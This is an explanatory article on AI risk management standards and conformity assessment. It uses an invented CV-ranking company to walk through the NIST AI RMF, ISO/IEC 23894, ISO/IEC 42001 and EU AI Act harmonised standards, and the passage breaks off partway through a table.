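# AI risk management standards and the reliability of tests for conformity to them

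## What AI standards are and why so many appeared in 2023

AI risk management standards are published documents that set out how an organisation should find, judge and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. Standards bodies, governments and industry groups write them, and have written a great many since 2023. A trade has grown up alongside them, in which auditors, laboratories and software vendors charge to check whether a company or its AI system meets a given standard. It is called AI assurance, a term that covers any service or tool that measures, evaluates and communicates whether an AI system or its maker deserves trust.

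A check of this sort is of little use unless it is reliable, meaning that two assessors who look at the same thing, or one assessor who looks twice, reach the same result. (Engineers also use "reliable" in a different sense, for an AI system that keeps working without failure.) The check must also be valid: a test of fairness should measure fairness, not something easier to count. The assessor must be independent, meaning free from interests that could bias the result. Even a check that meets all these conditions does not show whether the companies that pass go on to do less harm.

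Larkfield, an invented company with sixty employees, sells software that ranks job applicants. A language model rented from a larger AI company turns each CV into a table of skills and past jobs. A second model, which Larkfield trained on its customers' past hiring decisions, turns the table into a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters in Dublin, New York and Singapore start at the top of the resulting list and often stop after twenty names. An applicant in place 150 may never learn that software put her there. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists employment among the high-risk categories of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Under the Act, Larkfield is the "provider" of the system and the employers who use it are "deployers".

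### Laws, standards, frameworks and company policies

A law binds Larkfield whether or not the company has agreed to it. Legislatures (the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, the US Congress, a city council) write laws, and regulators or courts enforce them.

A standard is a document of rules or guidelines for common and repeated use that interested parties agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. This definition is close to the entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary run by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), both in Geneva, write their AI standards together, so the documents carry both names, as in ISO/IEC 42001. Europe's own standards bodies are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and the engineers' association IEEE also publishes standards. Standards are voluntary until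 a law or a contract makes them binding. For example, if a bank buying Larkfield's software writes a standard into the purchase agreement, Larkfield has to follow it.

In an ISO or IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company cannot fail to conform to a document that contains only "should". Some standards set requirements for the product, and others for the management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct an activity. Larkfield could have an orderly management system and a bad ranking model, or the reverse.

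EU law gives a special effect to harmonised standards, which are European standards that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities treat a company that follows it as meeting the legal requirements it covers unless they can show otherwise. The Commission describes this "presumption of conformity" as moving the burden of proof onto public authorities. Documents that offer only guidance cannot have this effect, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service.

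A framework is looser than a standard. It is a structured set of recommended outcomes or activities, usually with no pass-or-fail requirements, and anyone may publish one. The best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. NIST (2023) states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users choose the parts that suit their resources.

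The last type of document is the company's own policy. Larkfield's managers might require an engineer to compare a new ranking model's scores for men and women before it is released. That comparison is a control, a specific technical or organisational measure for reducing a risk. The managers wrote the policy and can rewrite it next week. They also use it to put laws and standards into practice. A law may demand risk management and a standard may list what the process must contain, but somebody at Larkfield still has to assign the task and set a date for it.

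### From proposal to publication

Countries, not companies, vote at ISO and IEC. Each country has a national body, such as the British Standards Institution, and the bodies that take an active part in a committee are its participating members. Trade associations and similar groups can join as liaisons, who comment but do not vote. The rules are in the *Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) revised this year.

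A project starts with a proposal and, by default, a 12-week ballot. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve. At least four of them (five in a committee of 17 or more) must also promise to provide experts for the work. A member that votes no must give a reason, or its vote does not count.

The experts then form a working group and write a working draft. According to ISO's guide to the stages, they serve as independent experts and not as national delegates. The ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, objects that standards bodies may lack both the expertise and the incentive to serve the public interest, and that some participants have business models that may conflict with it.

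When the working group is satisfied with its text, it sends it to the whole committee as a committee draft. National bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment, and the committee must answer every comment. The committee circulates drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.

The draft then goes to public enquiry, where all national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on it. Each body shows the draft to interested people in its country, and their comments inform its position. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second condition is harder to meet. If 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against, the 70% in favour meets the first condition, but the 30% against fails the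 second. If six countries from outside the committee, which did none of the drafting, had also voted yes, the 9 objections would have been exactly a quarter of 36 votes and the draft would have passed.

A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft for a six-week vote under the same thresholds, and nobody may change the technical content at that stage. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached this vote within 36 months, though they may extend the deadline once by up to a year. Standards bodies generally review each published standard at least every five years, and the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* predicts that AI standards will need more frequent review.

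Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", reached through a process that tries to reconcile the arguments. It need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide who counts as a concerned interest and whether an objection is sustained. They must hear the objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but they need not succeed, and under the Directives sustained opposition does not give a right of veto. If there is still doubt about consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote may settle it, and the objectors can appeal.

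A published standard therefore records what most national bodies could accept, which may be quite different from what the best-informed expert on the committee would have written. One easy way to get agreement on a disputed threshold is to leave the number out. The Joint Research Centre seems to have had something like this in mind when it warned the European committees against requirements that are "overly abstract or open". Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, reports that one of these committees, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and describes heated disputes among them over speed and working methods.

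### Two meanings of risk

The word "risk" means something different in most management standards than in product-safety law. ISO 31000, the general ISO guideline on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a company's risk process are normally the company's own. The notes to the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its glossary entry *Risk*, add that the effect can be positive, negative or both. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act product-safety legislation at heart. The Act's *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines risk more narrowly as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which does not include positive effects or refer to objectives.

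Suppose Larkfield's model marks down applicants with long gaps in their work history, so that 500 qualified women a year miss out on an interview, and hardly any of them find out. Larkfield's risk manager, working from the company's objectives, considers lawsuits and lost customers. The manager puts the chance of a €1 million claim at 2% a year, which is an expected loss of €20,000 a year. Insurance would cover most of that, so the manager could reasonably rate the risk as low. Under the product-safety meaning of risk, the harm to those 500 women a year is close to certain, and insurance doesn't help them.

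Under ISO 31000, a company chooses its own objectives, whereas the AI Act fixes in advance whose interests count by protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company can adopt "no applicant loses an interview unfairly" as an objective, since the notes to the definition allow for different kinds of objectives. The two meanings of risk are then similar, but the company remains free to choose other objectives. The Joint Research Centre regards the gap as fundamental, and finds that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI.

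### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment means finding out whether something meets stated requirements, by testing, inspection, audit or certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, sorts assessments by who carries them out.

When Larkfield checks its own software, that is a first-party assessment, even if it hires a consultant to do the work under its control. An outside name on a report is therefore weak evidence of independence. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the result. This is usually a customer, such as the bank that sends its own staff to inspect Larkfield before signing, but the term also covers consumer groups and regulators when they act on behalf of users. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

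In this vocabulary, "independent" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, namely free from another organisation's control or authority. Freedom from bias and conflicts of interest is called "impartiality". Neither definition covers who pays, so an auditor whom Larkfield selects and pays can still be a third party.

A certification would be a third-party assessor's written statement that Larkfield meets the requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, as CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, points out. Private certification bodies issue them. Accreditation is confirmation by an authoritative body, such as the UK Accreditation Service, that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial.

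### The documents of 2023

Eight publications make up most of what people mean by the 2023 wave.

- **26 January:** NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, a final text that followed two drafts and, by NIST's count, input from more than 240 organisations.
- **6 February:** ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO/IEC (2023) list as 26 pages of guidance on managing AI risk.
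- **22 May:** The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, in the European Commission's *M/593* (2023), to write standards in support of an AI Act that was itself still a proposal.
- **7 June:** Singapore announced the open-source release of AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, as the National Law Review reported in *Singapore Open-sources World's First AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023).
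- **June:** Google published its Secure AI Framework, a short set of principles for protecting AI systems from attack.
- **August:** OWASP, a non-profit group of software security specialists, issued version 1.0 of its list of the ten main security risks in applications built on large language models.
- **November:** The British and American cybersecurity agencies published joint guidelines for secure AI system development, with the backing of agencies in more than a dozen other countries.
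- **December:** ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems.

Everything on the list was available in a usable version except the European item, because the law was still a draft and the standards did not yet exist. Only two of the eight, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, are formal standards, and of those two, only ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can find a company has failed to meet. AI Verify produces test reports but does not give a verdict on the system. *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023), the launch announcement on Microsoft's news site, disclaims any guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias.

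NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894 were both under way before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain the whole wave of standards. ISO/IEC 23894 came out less than ten weeks after the release, and a public enquiry at ISO takes twelve weeks on its own. NIST's framework came out eight weeks after the release, but Congress had ordered it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Work began in 2021, well before generative AI was making headlines, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) noted. By luck, the framework appeared when everyone was talking about ChatGPT, and Privacy World, a legal blog, wrote that it could hardly have been timelier.

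ISO/IEC 42001 was published a little over a year after the chatbot's release. If work on it had started only then, the default ballots and comment periods in today's Directives, which add up to 38 weeks, would have left about four months for all drafting and revision. The project had almost certainly begun before the chatbot was released.

In Europe, the pressure for standards came from the AI Act. EU product law sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, so the Commission began talking to the standards bodies as soon as it proposed the Act in April 2021. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee that June. The Commission formally requested standards in May 2023, before the Act had been agreed. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, date the political agreement to December 2023, and the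 law entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission acknowledged in a later request that the Act was still a proposal when it made the first one.

Chatbots explain a smaller part of the list. OWASP's document is specifically about language models. Google's framework and the November guidelines cover AI security more broadly, and it is harder to say how far either would have got without the rush to build products on language models. Singapore's AI Verify is a mixed case. It had been in an international pilot since May 2022, and the version released in 2023 ran its technical tests on conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images. It could therefore have tested Larkfield's scoring model but not the language model that reads the CVs. However, the announcement of the 2023 release came with a discussion paper on the risks of generative AI, including hallucination, disinformation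 and copyright.

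## Risk management frameworks: the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894

Any organisation can apply the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894 to any AI system. Both describe how to manage risk but leave the organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has two parts. Part 1 discusses how to think about AI risk and what makes an AI system trustworthy. Part 2, the Core, lists what an organisation should have in place. NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. This is close to the AI Act's definition, except that NIST, like ISO, counts good consequences as well as bad ones. The Core also covers effects on individuals, communities and society, so the harm to the 500 women whom Larkfield's model marks down each year counts even if none of them sues.

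A trustworthy system has seven characteristics in NIST's account. Larkfield might turn them into questions like these:

- Valid and reliable: do applicants with high scores turn out to be good hires, and does the software keep working under load?
- Safe: can the system injure anyone? (This matters little for a ranking tool and a great deal for a robot.)
- Secure and resilient: can an applicant raise her score by hiding text in her CV?
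- Accountable and transparent: who answers for the ranking, and can applicants find out that it exists?
- Explainable and interpretable: can an engineer say why somebody came 150th, and can a recruiter make sense of a score of 63?
- Privacy-enhanced: does Larkfield keep more personal data than it needs?
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: does the model mark some groups down without good reason?

These can conflict. To compare scores for men and women, Larkfield has to know each applicant's gender, but it might prefer not to collect that information for privacy reasons. NIST leaves such trade-offs to management and treats measurements as the evidence for the decision.

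### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability across the whole organisation. Map covers the setting of a particular AI system, including its purpose, its users and the people it could hurt. Measure covers testing, and Manage covers deciding what to do with the results and watching the system after release. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories: 19 subcategories in Govern, 18 in Map, 22 in Measure and 13 in Manage.

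Most subcategories describe a result that the company should have achieved and leave open how to achieve it. Govern 1.6, for example, begins "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". A Larkfield engineer could show a spreadsheet with one row for the rented language model and another for the scoring model, giving the version, supplier, purpose and responsible person for each. An outsider could check the spreadsheet by looking for AI systems it omits.

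Measure 2.11 calls for the company to ensure that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". The evidence would be a test report with the data, code, model version, date and outcome. But the subcategory does not set a limit on how much bias is acceptable. If the report showed that men scored twenty points higher than equally qualified women, and the engineer filed it and took no further action, Larkfield would still have met the literal wording.

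Other subcategories are supposed to catch this. Under Manage 1.1, someone decides whether the system should go ahead. Measure 2.6, on safety, comes closest to a pass mark, because under it the remaining risk should not exceed the "risk tolerance", which the company sets itself under Map 1.5.

NIST also publishes an online companion Playbook that suggests actions for achieving the outcomes. It is voluntary too, and users can pick from it and write their own version.

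### Larkfield applies the framework

NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then begin with Map, although it allows any order.

For the Govern function, Larkfield's chief executive signs a short policy. It makes her responsible for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3) and gives the head of data science the job of running the tests (Govern 2.1). It also sets out what Larkfield will do if the language model fails or its supplier withdraws it (Govern 6.2).

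For the Map function, a product manager writes down what the software is for and how recruiters use it. Larkfield had expected recruiters to read the whole list, but the manager finds from usage logs that many stop after twenty names. An applicant who falls from 18th to 25th place may therefore lose an interview, while a fall from 118th to 125th makes no difference. A test that compared average scores over the whole list could miss this harm.

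For Measure, an engineer takes the CVs of 1,000 past applicants whom the software placed in the top twenty. She first runs them again unchanged, and twelve drop out of the top twenty because the language model does not always fill in its table the same way. Given this result, the managers decide that no more than 20 may drop out in the main test. The engineer then copies each CV and dates the earlier jobs eighteen months sooner, which opens a gap in the work history without changing the length of any job. When she ranks the copies against the original competitors, 180 drop out.

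Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. A colleague from another team is enough, so Larkfield can satisfy this subcategory without an outside check.

For Manage, NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Insurance would only transfer the cost of a lawsuit, so Larkfield chooses to mitigate. It replaces the dates in the table with the length of each job, retrains the scoring model and repeats the test, and this time 16 CVs drop out. The finished entry might look like this:

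| Field | Larkfield's entry | Relevant subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Qualified applicants with a career break, most of them women, fall below 20th place and miss an interview | Map 5.1 |
| Likelihood and size | Almost certain; about 500 women a year before the fix | Map 5.1 |
| Measure | Add an 18-month gap to 1,000 top-twenty CVs and rank them again | Measure 2.11 |
| Threshold | No more than 20 drop out of the top twenty | Map 1.5 |
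| Result | 180 before the fix, 16 after it | Measure 2.11 |
| Response | Mitigate: replace job dates with job lengths and retrain | Manage 1.3 |
| Remaining risk | The model may mark women down in other ways, such as for part-time work; not yet tested | Measure 1.1, Manage 1.4 |
| Owner | Head of data science, who can switch the ranking off | Govern 2.1, Manage 2.4 |
| Next check | Before any change to either model, and at least every three months | Govern 1.5, Measure 3.1 |

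The row on remaining risk is easy to leave out, but under Measure 1.1 the company should record the risks that it will not or cannot measure. The test measures only the effect of a career break, and without that row a manager could read the figure of 16 as proof that the model treats women fairly.

Companies collect such entries in a risk register. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide to technology risk in general, recommends using these registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders see technology risks alongside all the others. At a company as small as Larkfield, that might mean ten minutes at the monthly management meeting.

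### Profiles

The 72 subcategories have to fit every AI system, so they contain nothing specific to hiring, chatbots or power stations. The framework adds this detail through profiles, which NIST describes as implementations of the functions, categories and subcategories for a specific setting, based on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A company can write its own profile, and NIST writes some for general use.

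NIST released a profile for generative AI on 26 July 2024. It identifies risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and proposes actions against them. The summary page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the 12 risks, which are, lightly paraphrased:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false output that the model presents as fact
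- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, meaning problems in how people and the system work together, such as excessive trust
- damage to information integrity, for example through disinformation
- weaknesses in information security
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- problems in the value chain, meaning in components that come from other companies

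Larkfield's language model only turns CVs into tables, so several of these risks, such as helping someone make a nerve agent, hardly apply. Confabulation, however, is a direct threat to applicants. If the model leaves out a nursing qualification or invents a dismissal, the scoring model cannot detect the error. An engineer could test for this by comparing a few hundred tables with the original CVs and counting the errors. The general framework covers the same problem under Measure 2.5, which says the company should show that the system is valid and reliable, but readers would have to think of invented qualifications themselves.

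A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plan for it on 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to help operators of critical infrastructure tell their developers and suppliers what they need from an AI system. Examples include deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation (the system gets worse gradually instead of collapsing) and fail-safe operation. An engineer can test for all of these. If a plant operator states that a controller must return to a safe setting when it loses its sensors, an engineer can disconnect the sensors and check that it does. Conformity to a profile for a narrow field could therefore be easier to check than conformity to the framework it comes from, provided that NIST keeps the demands this concrete. The note also asks readers to report "confusion,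 contradiction, and ambiguity" and gaps in practical guidance, which suggests that NIST expects them to find some.

### ISO/IEC 23894

NIST's Core is organised by outcomes, whereas ISO/IEC 23894 describes a process with ordered steps. ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is essentially a supplement to the general guideline, ISO 31000, and needs to be read alongside it. It keeps ISO 31000's definition of risk and clause structure, and adds AI-specific guidance where the committee thought it necessary.

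The additions are uneven. One table lists the implications of each ISO 31000 principle for AI. For the principles that risk management should be integrated, structured and customised, the entry is "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018". The table has much more on inclusion. AI can affect people who had no previous connection with the organisation, and ISO/IEC recommend talking to a diverse range of groups, who can help to define fairness and spot bias. The table also expands on the principle that risk management should be dynamic, because AI systems can change as they learn, and laws and customers' expectations are changing too.

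ISO/IEC (2024), the European edition, has the same sequence of steps. Before assessing anything, the company defines the scope of the exercise and its risk criteria, which it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose Larkfield is worried about its supplier updating the language model. It decides that an update is acceptable if no more than 5 tables in 500 lose a job from the applicant's history. It then goes through five steps.

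1. Identify. ISO/IEC approach this through the organisation's AI-related objectives and through sources of risk, and annexes list common examples of both. Larkfield's objective is an accurate table, and the source of risk is a component that another company can change.
2. Analyse. Larkfield works out how likely the event is and what would follow. The supplier changed the model four times last year. An engineer runs 500 CVs through the old and new versions and finds that 30 tables have lost a job.
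3. Evaluate. Larkfield compares the result with the criterion. Thirty is more than five, so the risk needs treatment.
4. Treat. Larkfield chooses a response and writes a plan for it. It negotiates a contract that keeps the old version available for six months, and will test each new version before switching.
5. Monitor. The engineer runs the same 500 CVs every week, in case something changes in spite of the contract.

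Throughout, the company consults the people concerned and keeps records. Another annex gives an example of how these activities fit the life cycle of an AI system.

Setting the criteria first helps because a manager who already knows that 30 tables lost a job, and who has a release planned for Friday, may decide that 30 is acceptable. But neither ISO/IEC 23894 nor the NIST framework supplies the criteria. The contents page of ISO/IEC 23894 shows about three pages on identifying risks and less than one on evaluating them, which suggests that the committee had more to add on identification.

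The two documents work well together. Larkfield could follow the ISO/IEC steps as its method and use NIST's subcategories to check for anything it had missed. Both are only guidance, so a certifier could not certify Larkfield against either one.

### The revision of the NIST framework

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, published by the White House on 23 July 2025, recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Of these topics, the Core names only diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3 prioritizes "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", and Map 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context. Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact but does not mention climate. The recommendation did not mention fairness or bias, so as worded, Larkfield's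 test under Measure 2.11 could stay unchanged.

In mid-2026 NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still described version 1.0 as under revision, and for more than a year that notice was the only visible sign of the work. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft for public comment, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that NIST is adopting in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST presents the draft as the successor to the AI framework, so the new name does not limit it to machines cleverer than people, and Larkfield's CV software would presumably count as SI.

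Version 2.0 is therefore a draft, and version 1.0 remains the published framework. Some websites describe versions that NIST has not published. For example, *NIST AI RMF*, a guide for software developers, describes the four functions of a "1.1". The picture accompanying NIST's announcement still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the basic structure seems likely to remain, but a company that has filed its evidence by subcategory number may have to renumber some of it.

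### Can a company fail to follow the framework?

Companies tell customers that they follow the NIST framework, and some US state laws reward them for using it, so it would be useful to know how many actually do. The website *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* states that 78% of large enterprises with AI projects cite the framework, but it names no survey behind the number, so the figure is not usable evidence. NIST collects examples of organisations that use the framework, which show that some do, but not how many. A proper survey would also have to define use, since one company may only mention the framework in a policy while another has evidence for all 72 subcategories.

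The same vagueness leads to the main objection to the framework, that nobody can check conformity to it because no user can fail. NIST lets users choose which categories and subcategories to apply and set their own risk tolerance. Larkfield could choose the ten easiest subcategories, set a high risk tolerance and truthfully tell a customer that it uses the NIST framework. It is hard to think of anything an auditor could find that would disprove the statement.

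NIST would reply that it intended this. It wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a limit suited to ranking job applicants would not make sense for a power station. NIST also lists "measurable" among the framework's attributes, next to "flexibly applied". On this view, the measurable detail comes from other documents, mainly crosswalks and profiles.

The objection is stronger for some subcategories than for others. An assessor can fairly easily check the inventory of AI systems that Govern 1.6 calls for. Govern 4.1 asks for policies and practices that foster "a critical thinking and safety-first mindset", and two competent assessors could disagree after a week at Larkfield about whether it has them. The word "regularly", which appears in several subcategories, could mean every month to one assessor and every year to another.

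A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one document with those of another. If a subcategory of the NIST framework is vague, a crosswalk can point to a more specific control that covers the same ground. NIST and others have published crosswalks. Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched all 72 subcategories with his own set of controls for companies adopting AI. He judged that his controls met 47 of them directly and the other 25, about a third, only in part. He drafted the mapping with AI assistance, reviewed it himself the next day, and marked his confidence as high for 62 items and medium for 10. He was unusually open in publishing these details, but another reviewer might have reached a different count, and a company that uses a crosswalk is relying on its author's judgement.

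Company profiles answer the objection better. Once Larkfield has written its entry on career breaks, an outsider can ask whether the engineer ran the test, whether a second run gives a result close to 16, and whether the owner would switch the ranking off if the number rose above 20. Larkfield could fail on any of these. The objection therefore applies to the bare statement "we follow the NIST framework", but not to a specific record that a company makes while following it.

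The record cannot show whether 20 was the right limit. A competitor with the same software might have set its limit at 200 and released the original model, in which 180 applicants dropped out, with paperwork just as good as Larkfield's. An assessor who checked each company against its own profile would pass both, and a customer reading the two reports would learn little about which product was fairer.

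NIST's more recent work on testing keeps this flexibility. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own AI evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This may well produce better tests for each company, but the results will be harder to compare. A customer who wants to compare suppliers has to choose one test and one limit for all of them. The bank considering Larkfield's software, for example, could write the career-break test into the contract, with a limit of 20 in 1,000, and demand the same of Larkfield's competitor.

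## Management system standards: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for an organisation's management system. A company can meet or fail these requirements, and a certifier can give a certificate to a company that meets them. They suit organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them, so Larkfield and the bank considering its software could both apply for a certificate.

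### What the certificate covers

Suppose Larkfield and a competitor hold identical certificates for "the development and supply of applicant-ranking software". In a test on 500 CVs, Larkfield's language model loses a job from the applicant's history in 4 of them when it turns the CVs into tables, and the competitor's model does so in 60. Larkfield's managers have kept their limit of 5, and the competitor's managers have set a limit of 75. Both companies test every new version, compare the result with the limit, file the report and get a senior manager's approval. An auditor could find no fault with either management system, although the competitor's software makes fifteen times as many errors.

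Neither auditor would have made a mistake, because an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether the organisation meets the requirements for its management system. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding a technical diagnosis to audits of AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, treats evaluating the AI system as a separate task. To certify the product, a certifier would have to set the same limit for every supplier, say 10 lost jobs in 500 CVs, and test a particular version of the software against it, which Larkfield would pass and the competitor would fail.

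ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so that buyers do not mistake it for a product certificate (ISO/IEC, 2025). The best-known certificate holders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but CEPA notes that the certificate does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is free from bias.

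A certificate also does not show that Larkfield complies with the AI Act. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without changes as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, on 13 March 2026, but a separate standard, EN 18286, addresses the Act's requirements for providers of high-risk systems.

There is still a case for checking the organisation. The auditing firm Eticas has examined more than fifty AI systems, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls weak governance the primary failure in real incidents. In the firm's experience, systems discriminate because no process required anyone to test for fairness before release, not because bias is impossible to fix. Eticas sells audits, and its claim rests on judgement rather than a count of incidents, but it is plausible because a company that never tests for bias is unlikely to find it.

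### The requirements, clause by clause

The requirements take up about twelve pages, in clauses 4 to 10.

Clause 4 is about context. Larkfield has to work out what role it plays (it is a provider, and also a customer of the company that rents it the language model) and who its interested parties are. An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision or activity, whom it can affect, or who believes that it affects them. Job applicants therefore count, even if they have never heard of Larkfield. The company then decides which of these people's requirements it will address, and writes down the scope of its management system. Larkfield's scope statement might read:

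> The AI management system covers the design, training, testing, supply and support of Larkfield's applicant-ranking software, including the language model that Larkfield rents. It does not cover AI tools that staff use for office work.

The scope of a certificate matters because it may cover only part of a company's AI operations. A company could certify the component that reads CVs but not the one that scores them, and a buyer who saw "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website would not know. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hold their certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA.

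Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Top management must also name someone to make sure that the company conforms to the standard, and someone to report on the system's performance. At Larkfield, one person could do both.

Clause 6, on planning, covers risk assessment, impact assessment and the choice of controls. Clause 7, on support, requires the company to provide money, competent people, training and orderly documents. An auditor might ask whether the engineer who runs Larkfield's bias tests has studied statistics, and expect to see a record.

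Clause 8 covers operation. It returns to risk and impact assessment and requires Larkfield to carry out the processes it designed under clause 6, which many companies do less well than designing them. Larkfield has to do these assessments at planned intervals and whenever something significant changes.

Clause 9 requires the company to evaluate its own performance through monitoring, internal audits and regular reviews by top management. Clause 10, on improvement, covers what the company must do when it finds that it has broken a requirement. For example, if an engineer missed a test because she was on holiday and nobody else had the password, Larkfield must run the test late and also deal with the cause, perhaps by giving a colleague access.

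### The controls in Annex A

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, and Annex B adds about 25 pages of guidance on putting them into practice.

| Group | Controls | What Larkfield might have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy and a date for reviewing it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | A way for an engineer to raise a concern about the model |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | A record of the data, tools, computers and people the software depends on |
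| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | A written account of what a wrong ranking does to applicants |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Tests before release, monitoring after it, and event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | A record of which customers' hiring decisions went into the training data |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Instructions for recruiters and a plan for telling customers about incidents |
| A.9 Use of AI systems | 3 | Rules for Larkfield's own staff when they use AI systems |
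| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | A contract stating whether Larkfield or its supplier checks the language model for errors |

Nearly all the controls are activities. Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires Larkfield to define how it will verify and validate its software, but sets no minimum accuracy. When Eticas matched its own list of AI harms with the controls, it refused to treat "discrimination against protected groups" and "conduct an impact assessment" as equivalent, because the first is a harm and the second is an activity.

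ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to compare its controls with the 38 listed in Annex A and explain any omissions. The company does not have to adopt all 38, even though ISO/IEC label the annex "normative", which usually means mandatory.

### From a harm to a list of controls

The impact assessment and the risk assessment are easy to confuse because they overlap. In the impact assessment, the company assesses how its AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies through intended use or foreseeable misuse. In the risk assessment, it follows much the same steps as in ISO/IEC 23894 and also considers the consequences for itself. It must take the results of the impact assessment into account when it assesses risk.

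At Larkfield, a product manager carries out the impact assessment and finds that the language model sometimes leaves out a nursing qualification from a foreign university. The nurse then ranks lower, the hospital does not interview her, and nobody tells her why. If many hospitals buy the software, they could overlook a large share of foreign-trained nurses in a country that is short of nurses.

An engineer then estimates the likelihood for the risk assessment by running 200 CVs with foreign qualifications through the language model. Of the resulting tables, 14, or 7%, lack the qualification. Under Larkfield's criteria, an error that can prevent an applicant from getting an interview is acceptable in at most 1% of cases, so the company has to treat the risk. The managers decide to give the model a list of foreign nursing qualifications and to repeat the test on the same 200 CVs before each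 release.

The managers turn to Annex A only now, to check whether they have left out a necessary control. They find that they have no way for outsiders to report adverse impacts, which control A.8.3 calls for. An applicant is most likely to notice a missing diploma, but she never sees the table. The managers therefore add a link to the email that confirms each application, so that applicants can look at their table and report mistakes.

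The outcome goes into the statement of applicability, a document that contains the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding each one. ISO/IEC give examples of acceptable grounds for exclusion: the risk assessment shows no need for the control, and no law or other external requirement demands it. Two rows of Larkfield's statement might look like this:

| Control | Included | Reason |
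|---|---|---|
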